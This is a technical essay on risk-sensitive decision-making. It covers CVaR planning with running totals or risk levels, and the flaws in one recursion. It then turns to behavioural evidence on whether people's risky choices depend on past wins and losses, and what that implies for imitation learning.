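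The method was tested on a simulated robot that crosses a grid with craters. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and entering a crater a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes moves in the wrong direction. A single run produced policies for CVaR levels from 0.01 to 1, because the planner computes a value for every distance to the threshold, and changing the level only changes the starting distance. Under the more cautious policies, the robot entered fewer craters. At a level between about 0.5 and 0.6, it switched from the bottom corridor to a longer, safer route.

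After each move, the version that learns by trial and error can also calculate how the reward it received would have changed any other distance to the threshold. It therefore updates its estimates for all the distances on its grid at once, not just for the one the robot was at.

### Discounted rewards

With discounting, the planner has to put past and future rewards on the same scale. One way is to remember both the discounted total and the current discount factor, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz do. Pires and colleagues combine the two into a single number, which they call the stock:

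C_{t+1} = (C_t + R_{t+1})/γ.

Dividing by γ restates past rewards at the scale of the current step. If G_t is the return still to come, discounted back to step t, then

C_0 + G_0 = γ^t (C_t + G_t).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the coin pays 10. The player arrives in s with a stock of 10/0.9 = 11.11. If the risky option then pays 10, the stock and the new payment add up to 21.11. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 19, which is what the two payments were worth at the start (10 + 9).

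In a problem with no fixed end, a player who tracks the stock may not need to track the time as well. This works if multiplying every outcome by the discount factor γ never changes which of two distributions the player prefers. A CVaR player meets this condition if the stock starts at −z, because the shortfall below zero then scales with the outcomes. That player still has to remember the running total. An exponential player doesn't meet the condition and, with discounting, has to track the time but not the total.

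A constant γ doesn't describe everyone. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so each extra step of delay matters less than the one before. With k = 1, one step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 1/2 at the start and by 10/11 nine steps later. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) adapts the stock to this case by dividing it at each step by that step's factor. The player then needs to know the time as well as the stock. The paper proves that planning backwards still finds the best policy if the horizon is finite and known.

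For problems with no end, one proposal is to follow the player's real preferences up to some horizon, then switch to a risk-neutral policy with ordinary discounting. There is a bound on how much worse off this can leave the player. The approximation works because, under certain conditions, a smooth utility function becomes almost risk-neutral about the distant future.

An observer who sees an agent pass up the nearest prize can't tell from that alone whether it is patient or cautious. In an example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent on a grid must commit to one of six prizes, some near and risky, others distant and safer. Each of the six combinations of three attitudes to risk and two kinds of discounting leads to a different choice. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer prize and both risk-averse agents a more distant one.

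### Planning with whole distributions

The recursion for expected utility stores one number for each combination of state and total. Distributional dynamic programming stores the whole distribution of future returns, but on its own it can optimise expected utility only when the utility is risk-neutral or exponential. Pires and colleagues show that adding the running total to the state removes this limit. Over a finite number of steps and without discounting, the method can then optimise any expected utility, as well as some scores that are not expected utilities.

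The main condition is a form of the independence property. If one plan is at least as good as another from every possible starting point, it must still be at least as good when chance decides the starting point. With discounting, multiplying all outcomes by the discount factor γ must not reverse a preference. If the problem also has no fixed end, the guarantee requires that a small change in the distribution changes the score by at most a proportional amount.

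An example from their paper shows what can go wrong without this last requirement. At each step, a player can either collect 1 and stop, or collect nothing and wait. Later rewards are discounted, but the player only cares whether the return is above zero. Waiting one more step does no harm, since the discounted reward will still be above zero. A planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting will therefore wait at every step and never collect anything.

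The starting stock can also set an agent's goal. Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the Atari game Pong and used the stock to specify its target final score. The agent could reach a range of scores without further training.

### Mean and variance

Many investors judge a distribution by its mean and variance, for example by the mean minus λ times the variance. No utility function can express this in general, because the variance measures distances from the mean, and the mean itself depends on the policy. But the planner can guess the mean, much as a CVaR planner tries out thresholds. Wang and Chapman give the formula for costs, and for returns it becomes

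mean − λ · variance = max_m E[ G − λ(G − m)² ].

For a fixed m, this is an expected-utility problem, and the best m turns out to be the actual mean.

In the gamble, always playing risky has a mean of 10 and a variance of 50, and always playing safe has a mean of 9 and a variance of 25. Bob's policy has a mean of 9.5 and a variance of 32.75, and is the best when λ is between about 0.029 and 0.065. Ann's policy is never the best, because it has the same mean as Bob's and a higher variance.

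The criterion can also make a player prefer a smaller return, because for a fixed m, utility falls once the return exceeds m + 1/(2λ). Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) warn in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that someone with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance down.

They study players who want a high mean but must keep the variance below a limit. In one of their examples, a player can leave at once with nothing or accept a coin flip that pays 0 or 1. After the flip, the player can take another 1 or decline it. A player who remembers the result takes the extra 1 only if the coin paid 0, so always ends with 1. A player who can't remember it has to leave at once to avoid all variance, and ends with nothing.

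Choosing at random can also help when the variance is limited. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the variance must not exceed 1/2. A player who always takes the same action must choose the first and gets nothing. Taking the second action 29% of the time keeps the variance just under the limit and gives an average reward of 0.29.

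Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that a player who knows the state, the time and the running total, and who can choose at random, does as well as one who remembers the full history. For any policy that uses the full history, we can record how often it takes each action for each combination of time, state and total. A new policy that chooses at random with those frequencies has the same chance of reaching each state and total at every step, so the two policies have identical return distributions.

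The argument doesn't depend on the mean or the variance. A policy that depends only on the state, the time and the running total can reproduce a person's return distribution exactly, whatever the person remembers and whatever their attitude to risk. The policy may choose differently from the person in individual episodes, for example if the person acts on a superstition about an earlier state.

Finding the best policy is harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean while keeping the variance below a given limit. No known method is fast on every such problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses a game that ends immediately with a result of zero half the time. Otherwise, the player adds or subtracts each number in a list of whole numbers. The variance is zero only if the result is always zero, so the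 player has to split the list into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known hard problem.

The problem remains hard for players who can't see the running total, even when all the numbers are small. If they can see it, small whole-number rewards make several versions of the problem manageable, including deciding whether a policy can have exactly a given mean and a variance below a given limit. Remembering the total can therefore make a good policy easier to find, as well as making better policies possible.

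### When the total is the wrong thing to remember

The backward proof needs only two facts about the running total. The player can update it using the latest reward, and its final value determines the player's utility. Any other summary of the past with these two properties would also work.

A city that manages stormwater may care about the highest level the water reaches, not the sum of the levels over time. Wang and Chapman describe their own method for minimising the CVaR of such a maximum. The planner remembers the highest cost so far, Y, and updates it by

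Y_{t+1} = max(c_t, Y_t),

where c_t is the latest cost. The rest works as before, including the search for a threshold. The total would be of no use here, because costs of 5 and 5 have the same sum as costs of 10 and 0 but a different maximum.

Some goals require an agent to track several numbers. An investor who wants to limit their largest fall from a peak has to track their current wealth, its highest value so far and the largest fall so far. Pires and colleagues use a separate stock for each quantity when an agent tries to keep several quantities close to their targets, as an animal does with food and water.

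### How many totals are there?

The gamble has only two possible totals in s, but longer problems can have far more. If each reward is a whole number between −K and K, there are at most 2KT + 1 possible totals after T steps. With rewards of up to 10 and 48 steps, that is at most 961 totals for each state, which a computer can easily handle. But if the first reward is 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4, and so on, every sequence of rewards has a different total, and after 48 steps there are about 281 trillion possible totals.

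The usual solution is to round the rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis round each one down to a multiple of a small δ, so the total over T steps is off by at most δT. With δ = 0.01 and 48 steps, the error is at most 0.48. If one more point of return never changes the player's utility by more than L, rounding changes the utility of any episode by at most LδT.

Muni and colleagues round the distance to the threshold itself. They plan once rounding down and once rounding up, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the best possible CVaR. If neighbouring grid points are Δ apart, each bound is within

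γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

of the true value. With γ = 0.95 and Δ = 0.01, this is 0.19 for a risk-neutral player and 3.8 at a CVaR level of 0.05. These are worst cases, and in the crater experiment the two bounds came together as the grid became finer. Still, the guarantee is weakest for the most cautious players, and an imitator that remembers a rounded total faces a similar problem.

If the planner doesn't know the environment's probabilities, it has to estimate them from samples. Chávez and Li calculate how many samples are enough to come within ε of the best achievable value. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number grows in proportion to

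(number of states) × (number of actions) × T⁴ L² / ε²,

for costs between 0 and 1 per step. For general utility functions, this improves on an earlier bound by a factor of about T³. The number of possible totals doesn't appear in the formula. The planner has to learn how the environment behaves, but once it knows a reward, it can update the total by simple addition.

The formula depends on caution through L. For CVaR, one more unit of cost can change the quantity inside the average by up to 1/α, so L is about 1/α. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore multiplies the number of samples in this bound by about 100.

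## Can the imitator track a risk level instead of the running total?

A running total can grow without limit, and the grid a planner needs for it depends on the size of the rewards. For CVaR, an imitator might instead remember the risk level α, which rises or falls with chance events but always stays between 0 and 1.

At level 0.75, Bob cares about the worst three quarters of his outcomes. His return is 0 or 10 if he loses the coin toss and 14 if he wins it, so the worst three quarters contain every episode where he loses and half of those where he wins. His level therefore becomes 1 after a loss, since every outcome still possible counts, and 0.5 after a win, since only half of the episodes count.

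These levels lead to Bob's choices. At level 1 he compares averages, so he picks risky, which averages 5, over safe, which averages 4. At level 0.5 he looks at the worst half of each option's outcomes, which is 0 for risky and 4 for safe, so he picks safe. He doesn't need to remember the 10 he has won, because it adds the same amount to both options.

### The decomposition theorem

*Multistage Optimization* (Pflug and Pichler, 2011) proves the general rule. The CVaR of a fixed policy is a weighted average of the CVaRs after the next chance event, each at its own level. If the event leads to state s′ with probability p(s′), then

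CVaR_α(G) = min_ξ Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(G | s′),

where each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/α, and the average of ξ, Σ p(s′) ξ(s′), is 1.

The factor ξ(s′) is how many times more common s′ is among the worst outcomes than among all outcomes. Lost tosses make up half of all Bob's episodes but two thirds of the worst three quarters, so their factor is 4/3 and the new level is 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. For won tosses the factor is 2/3 and the new level is 0.5. Bob's CVaR is therefore

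(2/3) · 5 + (1/3) · 14 = 8.0,

which agrees with the threshold method.

The proof uses the fact that CVaR at level α is also the lowest average obtainable by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. The change can be made in two stages, first to the probabilities of the states s′ and then to the probabilities of the outcomes that follow each state. If the first stage multiplies the probability of s′ by ξ(s′), the second can multiply the probabilities of the outcomes that follow s′ by at most 1/(αξ(s′)). The lowest average obtainable for those outcomes is therefore their CVaR at level αξ(s′).

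Pflug and Pichler use an example from Artzner and colleagues to show why the level has to change. A fair coin decides between two lotteries, each with three equally likely results. The first pays −10, 12 or 14, and the second pays −20, 22 or 22. At level 2/3, each lottery is worth 1, the average of its two worst results. But before the coin lands, the worst two thirds of the six results are −20, −10, 12 and 14, which average −1. Someone who kept the level at 2/3 would value the game at −1 while knowing they would value it at 1 once the coin landed. With the correct levels, 1 for the first lottery and 1/3 for the second, the later values combine to −1.

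### Why researchers liked it

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned the theorem into a planning method. They added the level y to the state and let the planner choose the best action for each combination of state and level. For rewards instead of costs, their recursion is

V(s, y) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ min_ξ Σ P(s′|s,a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

The player starts at y = α and multiplies the level by ξ(s′) after each move. The method seemed to give the best policy for every starting level in one computation. The same grid of levels also works whether the rewards are cents or millions.

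Chow and colleagues offered a second interpretation, in which an adversary tampers with the probabilities. At level α, it can multiply them by factors whose product along any path is at most 1/α, its budget. Bob's adversary has a budget of 4/3 and uses all of it to make a lost toss more likely. After a loss it can do no further harm, so Bob can then compare averages. Under a nested CVaR, the adversary would get a new budget at every step, which explains why nested players are so cautious.

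In their experiment, a simulated robot crossed a grid of 3,312 states with 80 obstacles, and the planner used 21 risk levels. They shifted some of the obstacles at random to simulate map errors. A risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of 400 runs, while the policy for risk level 0.11 failed in only 5. The average cost of its successful trips was about 4% higher.

The level also resembles a mood that changes with the player's luck. *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals* (Pflug and Pichler, 2015) argues that a decision maker's preferences must change with new information to stay consistent with the original goal. Bob becomes bolder after a loss and more cautious after a win. His mood stays the same on average, because the factors average 1 and so the new levels average 0.75.

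### Where the recursion fails

The theorem is about a fixed policy, but Chow and colleagues used it to search for the best policy. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this search can give a wrong answer, however fine the grid of risk levels. By then several other algorithms relied on the recursion, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

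In one of their counterexamples, a fair coin decides whether the player receives 200 or must choose between passing, making a modest bet and making a large bet. The starting level is 0.5.

| Action | Payoff | Worst half of all outcomes | CVaR at level 0.5 | Level when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modest bet | −100 (1/2), 400 (1/2) | −100 (1/2), 200 (1/2) | 50 | 0.5 |
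| Large bet | −600 (1/4), 600 (3/4) | −600 (1/4), 200 (3/4) | 0 | 0.25 |

The modest bet is best. The last column applies the decomposition theorem to each action and shows how much of what can happen after the coin toss belongs to the worst half of all outcomes.

The recursion starts at the choice and finds the best action there for each risk level. Passing is best below 0.5, and the large bet is best above it. At exactly 0.5, both are worth 0 and the modest bet is worth −100, so the modest bet is not the best action at any level.

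The recursion then finds the level that gives the lowest value from the start. If the level at the choice is 0.5, the two results of the coin toss get equal weight, and the value is (0 + 200)/2 = 100. A level of 0.25 gives 150, because the certain 200 gets more weight. A level of 0.75 gives 200, because the player would then make the large bet. The lowest value is 100, so the recursion returns 100 and selects passing or the large bet, both of which are actually worth 0.

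The recursion is wrong because it reverses the order of two choices. A real player chooses an action, and that action determines which outcomes are the worst. In the recursion, the player sees the level first and can choose a different action for each level. This can raise the value but never lower it, because a maximum of minimums is never greater than the corresponding minimum of maximums. Hau and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any starting level strictly between 0 and 1.

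This player doesn't need a memory, because there is only one state with a choice and only one way to reach it. The error doesn't affect methods that use the running total. With a threshold of 200, such a method finds the modest bet and its correct value of 50.

In the gamble that Ann and Bob play, the recursion gives a correct answer at every starting level. A player who loses the toss can return at most 10 and one who wins it returns at least 10, so under any plan the worst outcomes come from lost tosses first. In the counterexample, the certain 200 lies between the good and bad results of both bets, so the plan affects how many of the worst outcomes come from each side of the coin.

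### Inconsistent levels

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to levels that contradict the player's own actions. The recursion's policy passes at levels up to 0.5 and makes the large bet above that. If the recursion starts at 0.5, the level is still 0.5 when the player reaches the choice, so the player passes. But if the player passes, all of the worst outcomes come from this side of the coin, and the level should be 1. At level 1 the policy makes the large bet, so no level is consistent with what the player does.

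They prove that the recursion never understates the CVaR of a policy that depends on the level. It gives the exact value only if some assignment of levels fits both the worst outcomes and the policy's actions. For example, a policy that makes the modest bet at levels of 0.5 and above, and passes at lower levels, has consistent levels when it starts from 0.5. The recursion correctly values it at 50.

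However, no policy based on the state and the current level can be optimal for every starting level. In the same problem, a player who starts at 0.25 should pass, one who starts at 0.5 should make the modest bet, and one who starts at 0.75 should make the large bet, yet all three are at level 0.5 when they choose. For the first player, the worst quarter of outcomes is all zeros from passing, and it makes up half of the outcomes on the side of the coin where the player chooses. For the third, the worst three quarters contain every 200, all the losses of 600 and a third of the wins of 600. Those losses and wins again make up half of the outcomes on that side.

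Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each starting level. This gives up one of the method's main advantages, though the level is still bounded, which is convenient. They leave open whether, for a given starting level, every history-dependent policy has a level-based equivalent whose value the recursion computes correctly.

### What still works

The decomposition theorem still holds for evaluating a fixed policy, even one whose actions depend on what has happened, as long as those actions don't change with the level being tried in the calculation. For Ann's policy at level 0.75, the theorem gives (2/3) · 4 + (1/3) · 10 = 6.0, which is the correct CVaR. An engineer who already has a copy of Ann could use the theorem to check the copy's CVaR.

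Planning with a risk level also works for value at risk, the return that marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes. Hau and colleagues explain that its decomposition takes a maximum over the possible levels instead of a minimum. The player also maximizes over actions, and the two maximums can be taken in either order.

But a player who follows such a plan still has to keep track of rewards, because the player calculates the risk level from them. In the procedure described in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026), the player tracks the distance to a target return, as in the threshold method. In each new state, the player looks up the level at which the best achievable value at risk covers that distance, and takes the best action for that level.

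### Finding a demonstrator's level

An imitator that sees the rewards can add them up to get the running total, without knowing what the demonstrator wants or plans to do next. But it can't observe the demonstrator's risk level directly, or calculate it from the record alone.

Suppose an imitator knows that a demonstrator in the counterexample started at level 0.5 and has just reached the choice. The level is now 1 if the demonstrator intends to pass, 0.5 if they intend to make the modest bet, and 0.25 if they intend to make the large one. To find the level, the imitator would first have to know the action it is trying to predict. Pflug and Pichler make a similar point about their changing risk measures, which depend on the problem and "do not constitute an a priori rule".

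Even honest reports of the demonstrator's level might not help the imitator. The players who started at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would all report 0.5 and then take three different actions. An imitator given only the state and the level would average their choices, just as a clone given only s averages Ann's choices.

The level is also tied to CVaR, and Ann's choices don't fit CVaR. In s, risky is better than safe only at levels above 5/6, so Ann would need a level of at most 5/6 when behind and at least 5/6 when ahead. But in this gamble the level after a loss is never lower than the level after a win, and the two are equal only for a player who starts at level 1 and is risk-neutral throughout.

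A player who starts at level 0.25 comes closest to matching Ann. After a loss, their level rises to 0.5 and they play safe, as Ann does. After a win, it falls to 0, where only the worst case counts, so under the recursion they play safe again. This policy has the same CVaR at level 0.25 as Ann's, but Ann gambles when she is ahead, so an imitator that followed the level would never get her return of 20.

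## Do people act on what they have already won or lost?

Ann, who gambles when she is ahead, shows what psychologists call the house-money effect, and Bob, who gambles when he is behind, shows the break-even effect. *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (Thaler and Johnson, 1990) describes both and includes experiments with real money.

Thaler reprinted three of their problems in *Mental Accounting Matters* (1999). Seventy percent of people who had just won $30 accepted a coin flip to win or lose $9, but only 40% accepted it after losing $30. After that loss, however, 60% preferred a one-in-three chance of winning $30 to a certain $10. The options in each problem have practically the same average payoff, so a risk-neutral person would have no reason to prefer either.

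*Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* summarizes Thaler and Johnson's results as showing that people usually take less risk after a loss, unless the gamble could win the money back. Someone who has lost 30, for example, could win it back with a gamble that pays 30, but not with one that pays 9. An imitator would therefore have to know how large the loss was, not just that there had been one.

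One explanation of the house-money effect is that people mind losing money less when they have just won it. *Why are gainers more risk seeking* (Peng, Miao and Xiao, 2013) tested this idea in two-stage gambles with 915 students. The effect also appears among horse-race bettors. According to *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, they place riskier bets after gains, mostly with the money they have won, and play safe after losses. They like to finish even, but don't necessarily take more risk to do so.

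### A game show with no running total

In the television show "Deal or No Deal", a contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases, each holding a different sum of money. Over up to nine rounds, the contestant opens the other briefcases, which gradually reveals which sums their own doesn't hold. After each round, a banker offers to buy the contestant's briefcase, and accepting the offer ("Deal") ends the game. A scoreboard shows the offer and the remaining prizes, so the current state contains everything that matters for future payments.

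In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed the choices of 151 game-show contestants in three countries. The average prize was about 400,000 euros in the Dutch version, 100,000 in the American one and 25,000 in the German one. In each round, they compared contestants by the average of their remaining prizes. They classed contestants as losers if they would still be in the bottom third after opening the best possible briefcase next, and as winners if they would still be in the top third after opening the worst. They also ran the game in a classroom. The table gives the share of offers that each group accepted.

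| | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Classroom, average prize 40 euros | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Losers accepted least often, although the banker tended to offer them a larger share of the average remaining prize. Winners also accepted less often than neutral contestants. These differences are small, and with about 70 to 120 televised choices in each group, they could easily be due to chance. If both effects are real, neither Ann nor Bob is typical, because the most cautious people are those who have been neither lucky nor unlucky.

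Frank, a Dutch contestant, is an extreme case. In round 7 he opened the last briefcase with a large prize, and the average of his remaining prizes fell from 102,006 euros to 2,508. Two rounds later he turned down a guaranteed 6,000 euros for an even chance of 10 or 10,000, and won 10. Susanne, a very lucky German contestant, turned down a guaranteed 125,000 euros for an even chance of 100,000 or 150,000, and won 150,000.

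Contestants receive nothing until the game ends, so Frank's running total stayed at zero throughout, while the amount he could expect to win changed. Adding the running total to an imitator's state would therefore not help it reproduce his choices.

Post and colleagues explain such choices with prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, and people take risks to avoid them. A common version values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25x^0.88. The reference point then determines how much a person would accept in place of an even chance of 25,000 or 75,000 euros:

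| Reference point | How the two prizes look | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | a loss and a gain | 44,169 |
| 75,000, after bad luck | a loss and breaking even | 52,255 |
| 25,000, after good luck | breaking even and a gain | 47,745 |

A person whose reference point adjusts slowly will gamble more after either bad or good luck. In the model that Post and colleagues fitted, the reference point depends on the current offer and on how the average prize has changed, both over the last two rounds and since the start. The model correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch contestants' choices, compared with 76% for a model with a single utility function.

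Another possible explanation is that bad luck lowers the stakes and people are less cautious about small amounts. To separate the two explanations, Post and colleagues had 40 students play for an average prize of about 40 euros and another 40 play for about 400. Both groups stopped in round 6.9 on average, and the highest offers they refused averaged about 82% of the remaining prizes' mean value. The students' choices depended on their luck during the game but hardly on the tenfold difference in stakes.

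This is hard to explain with one ordinary utility function for money. A prize of 100 euros is good news to a student who expected 40 and bad news to one who expected 400, but the function would give it the same value for both. Post and colleagues do not rule out expected utility altogether, because an unusual utility function that depends on earlier outcomes might fit. An imitator would still have to remember those outcomes.

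### When does the count start again?

Studies of behaviour after losses often contradict each other. In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) proposed that people take less risk after a realised loss but more after one that is still only on paper. A loss is realised when money moves from one account to another, for example when a gambler settles up.

*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 participants. Each could bet up to 2 euros on each of four rolls of a die. They received seven times their stake if their one lucky number came up and lost the stake otherwise. After the third roll, one group received their earnings so far, and the other played on without settling up.

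In the replication, people with a paper loss bet 16 cents more on the last roll, on average, than people with a realised loss. This gap was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents in Imas's original experiment. The replication also did not find that people with paper losses raised their bets. For gains, which Imas had not analysed, the gap was 22 cents and significant. These effects are modest, given that people could bet up to 2 euros.

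Loss aversion can explain the result for gains. Suppose a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A bet of 2 euros has a one-in-six chance of a 12-euro profit, and that chance is worth 12/6 = 2. For someone starting afresh, the possible loss counts as 2.25 × 2 × 5/6 = 3.75, so they refuse the bet. For someone with at least 2 euros of paper winnings, losing only reduces a gain, so the possible loss counts as 2 × 5/6 = 1.67 and they take the bet. Participants with a paper gain hardly ever bet more than they had won, as this explanation predicts.

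The effect seems to depend on having a small chance of a large win. Merkle and colleagues found no significant difference between paper and realised outcomes in two more experiments, with 304 participants in total. In one, wins and losses were equally likely, and in the other, losses were rarer but larger. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference with rare, large losses, although people still took more risk after gains and less after losses. Mueller-Dethard (2018) reported in an earlier presentation of this research that the way people settle their gains and losses also matters.

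Realised gains may also change what people believe about themselves. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) found that investors who more often sold at a gain were overconfident about their ability to invest. They attribute this to people judging their ability by the gains and losses they have realised, rather than by their whole portfolio. In an experiment, judging themselves this way led people to take more risk. Such an investor might have the same attitude to risk as before, but a higher opinion of their own skill.

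### Points, targets and balloons

People can also keep track of how far they are from a goal. Nils Kolling, Marco Wittmann and Matthew Rushworth (2014) had people collect points towards a target in a short series of choices, each between a smaller, more likely reward and a larger, less likely one. The researchers calculated "risk pressure", the number of points still needed divided by the number of choices left. As it rose, people chose the riskier option more often.

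A target gives even a risk-neutral person a reason to remember their points. If someone needs 20 points from the next two choices and the safe option gives 8, choosing it twice is sure to fail. The experiment therefore shows that people can track the distance to a target and act on it, but not that they would set one themselves. Some evidence suggests they do. Post and colleagues describe a study of the British "Deal or No Deal" in which contestants seemed to use an income threshold as one of two criteria. In related laboratory experiments, the threshold mattered much more.

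Past results can affect a choice in other ways. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had 23 students each inflate 30 simulated balloons. Each successful pump earned 10 points, but if the balloon burst, the student lost all the points earned on it. Students could keep their points by stopping, and each new balloon started at zero. The best plan was to stop after 64 pumps, but the students averaged 29.

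An imitator that sees the pump count doesn't need to remember the points earned on the current balloon, because the count gives the running total. But earlier balloons also mattered. In the fitted model, the more cautious half of the students gave more weight to when the previous balloon had burst, while the bolder half gave more weight to the current pump count. The students didn't know how likely a burst was, so a cautious student who stopped early after one may have been learning the odds rather than reacting to lost points.

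Some of the ways people react to past wins and losses are just bad betting. Elm Wealth (2016) had people bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time, starting with 25 dollars. A good rule is always to bet 20% of the account on heads, so the first bet is 5 dollars and the next is 6 after a win or 4 after a loss. Only 21% of players reached the maximum payout of 250 dollars, though about 95% should have. Many bet too much, too little or erratically, and some bet on tails. An imitator that copied all of this would copy mistakes along with any attitude to risk.

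### Fifteen people who could see the total

Lazzati and Metelli directly tested whether people act on their running total. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a problem with five steps and four levels: low, medium, high and top. Players start at medium. At each step they can stay and collect a moderate reward, forgo any reward for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level, or collect twice the moderate reward with a one-in-five chance of falling a level.

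The questions specified a level, a step and the amount earned so far. Suppose a player is at the high level with two steps left, and takes the double reward at the last step, as everyone should. The options are then:

| Action now | Further earnings |
|---|---|
| Stay | 300 euros for certain |
| Take the double reward | 400 (80%) or 260 (20%) |
| Try to climb | 1,000 (1/3) or 200 (2/3) |

The researchers asked about this situation with eight totals between 0 and 1,000 euros. A person with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of their total equally, would take the double reward at the five totals up to 130 euros and try to climb at 200, 300 and 1,000. This pattern is decreasing risk aversion, which also makes Ann gamble when she is ahead.

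Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the total. Only the total differed between questions about the same level and step, so this is the most direct evidence that people's choices in such problems are not Markov. But the sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own laboratory. Even for a random sample of 15, the 95% confidence interval for this proportion would run from about 42% to 85%.

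A participant could also easily appear to depend on the total by accident. About 30 of the questions had a counterpart that differed only in the total, and someone who ignored the total but answered 2% of those questions carelessly would have about a 45% chance of doing so. The participants also described their choices instead of playing, and each question stated the total. People who use a stated total might not keep track of it unaided. The researchers didn't ask about every total, and filled the gaps with the participant's answer for the nearest one.

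### The case for a memoryless imitator

If people judge each choice on its own, a habit called narrow bracketing, an imitator doesn't need to remember past rewards. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this habit in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) by asking 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

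The certain gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. This pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. Only 3% chose it. People who fail to combine two choices on the same page seem unlikely to combine a choice with everything they have won or lost in the past hour.

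Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker (2009) proved that narrow bracketers will make this kind of mistake in some set of choices, picking a combination that is worse than another available one, unless their absolute risk aversion is constant. Exponential utility meets that condition and, as in planning, makes the other gambles irrelevant to each choice.

If Ann bracketed narrowly, she would apply her square-root utility only to the choice in front of her. In s she would choose as if she had won nothing so far, so she would play safe whether the coin had paid 0 or 10. A clone that saw only s would copy her perfectly. An imitator that remembered the coin and applied her utility function to her total winnings would copy her less well, because it would gamble when the coin had paid 10.

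The small effects in the die experiment also support using a memoryless imitator. If forgetting whether someone has settled up changes the predicted bet by about 20 cents out of a possible 2 euros, the extra memory may not be worth adding. Five of the 15 participants in Lazzati and Metelli's study ignored the total even though every question stated it.

But people who bracket narrowly may still group several choices in one bracket. The Dutch game-show contestants behaved as if their wealth before the show was about 75,000 euros, far below their probable lifetime income, so they seem to have ignored much of their financial life outside the game, though their earlier luck in the game did affect their choices. The die experiment suggests that settling up can end a bracket. A memoryless imitator is therefore a good model of someone who starts a new bracket for every choice, but not of someone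 whose bracket lasts for a whole game or an evening at the casino.

### Which number do people remember?

Suppose a gambler wins 30 euros in the morning and cashes in the chips. In the afternoon they lose 20 and haven't settled up yet. They had hoped to finish the day 50 ahead. At noon they expected to go home with the 30 they had won, and they have since lowered that expectation halfway towards their actual position, to 20. The same gambler could be ahead or behind, depending on what they keep track of:

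| What the gambler tracks | Position now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total since the start | 10 ahead | Lazzati and Metelli varied this total alone |
| Total since the last reset | 20 behind | Merkle and colleagues compared groups that had and hadn't settled up |
| Realised gains only | 30 ahead | Gödker and colleagues linked these to confidence |
| Distance to a target | 40 short | Kolling and colleagues set targets for people |
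| A reference point that adapts | 10 behind | Post and colleagues changed stakes and expectations |

Settling up starts a new count of gains and losses without changing the total since the start, so it can separate the effects of the two. If people used only the total, settling up would not change their bets. The same experiment is also evidence against realised gains as the main influence on risk-taking. People who had just received a gain had more realised winnings to gamble with than people whose gain was still on paper, but they bet less.

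All the totals stay at zero throughout the game show, so it can separate their effect from that of an adapting reference point. It is less clear how to separate a reference point from a target, because a person who wants to get back to where they started has both, and in most games the two lead to the same choices. An experimenter would have to keep the target fixed while giving people time to get used to a loss. If they then became less willing to gamble, that would suggest an adapting reference point.

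An imitator that sees every reward can calculate the total since the start. To calculate the total since the last reset or the realised gains, it must also know when the person settled up. The rewards don't show a person's private target or how quickly they get used to a loss.

### People who abandon their plans

Remembering the right number may not be enough, because people don't always do what they planned. Eduardo Andrade and Ganesh Iyer (2009) compared the bets people planned with the bets they made in a series of gambles. People bet more than they had planned after losing, but kept to their plans after winning. Similarly, contestants in Post and colleagues' recordings often said they would play "just one more round" and then carried on.

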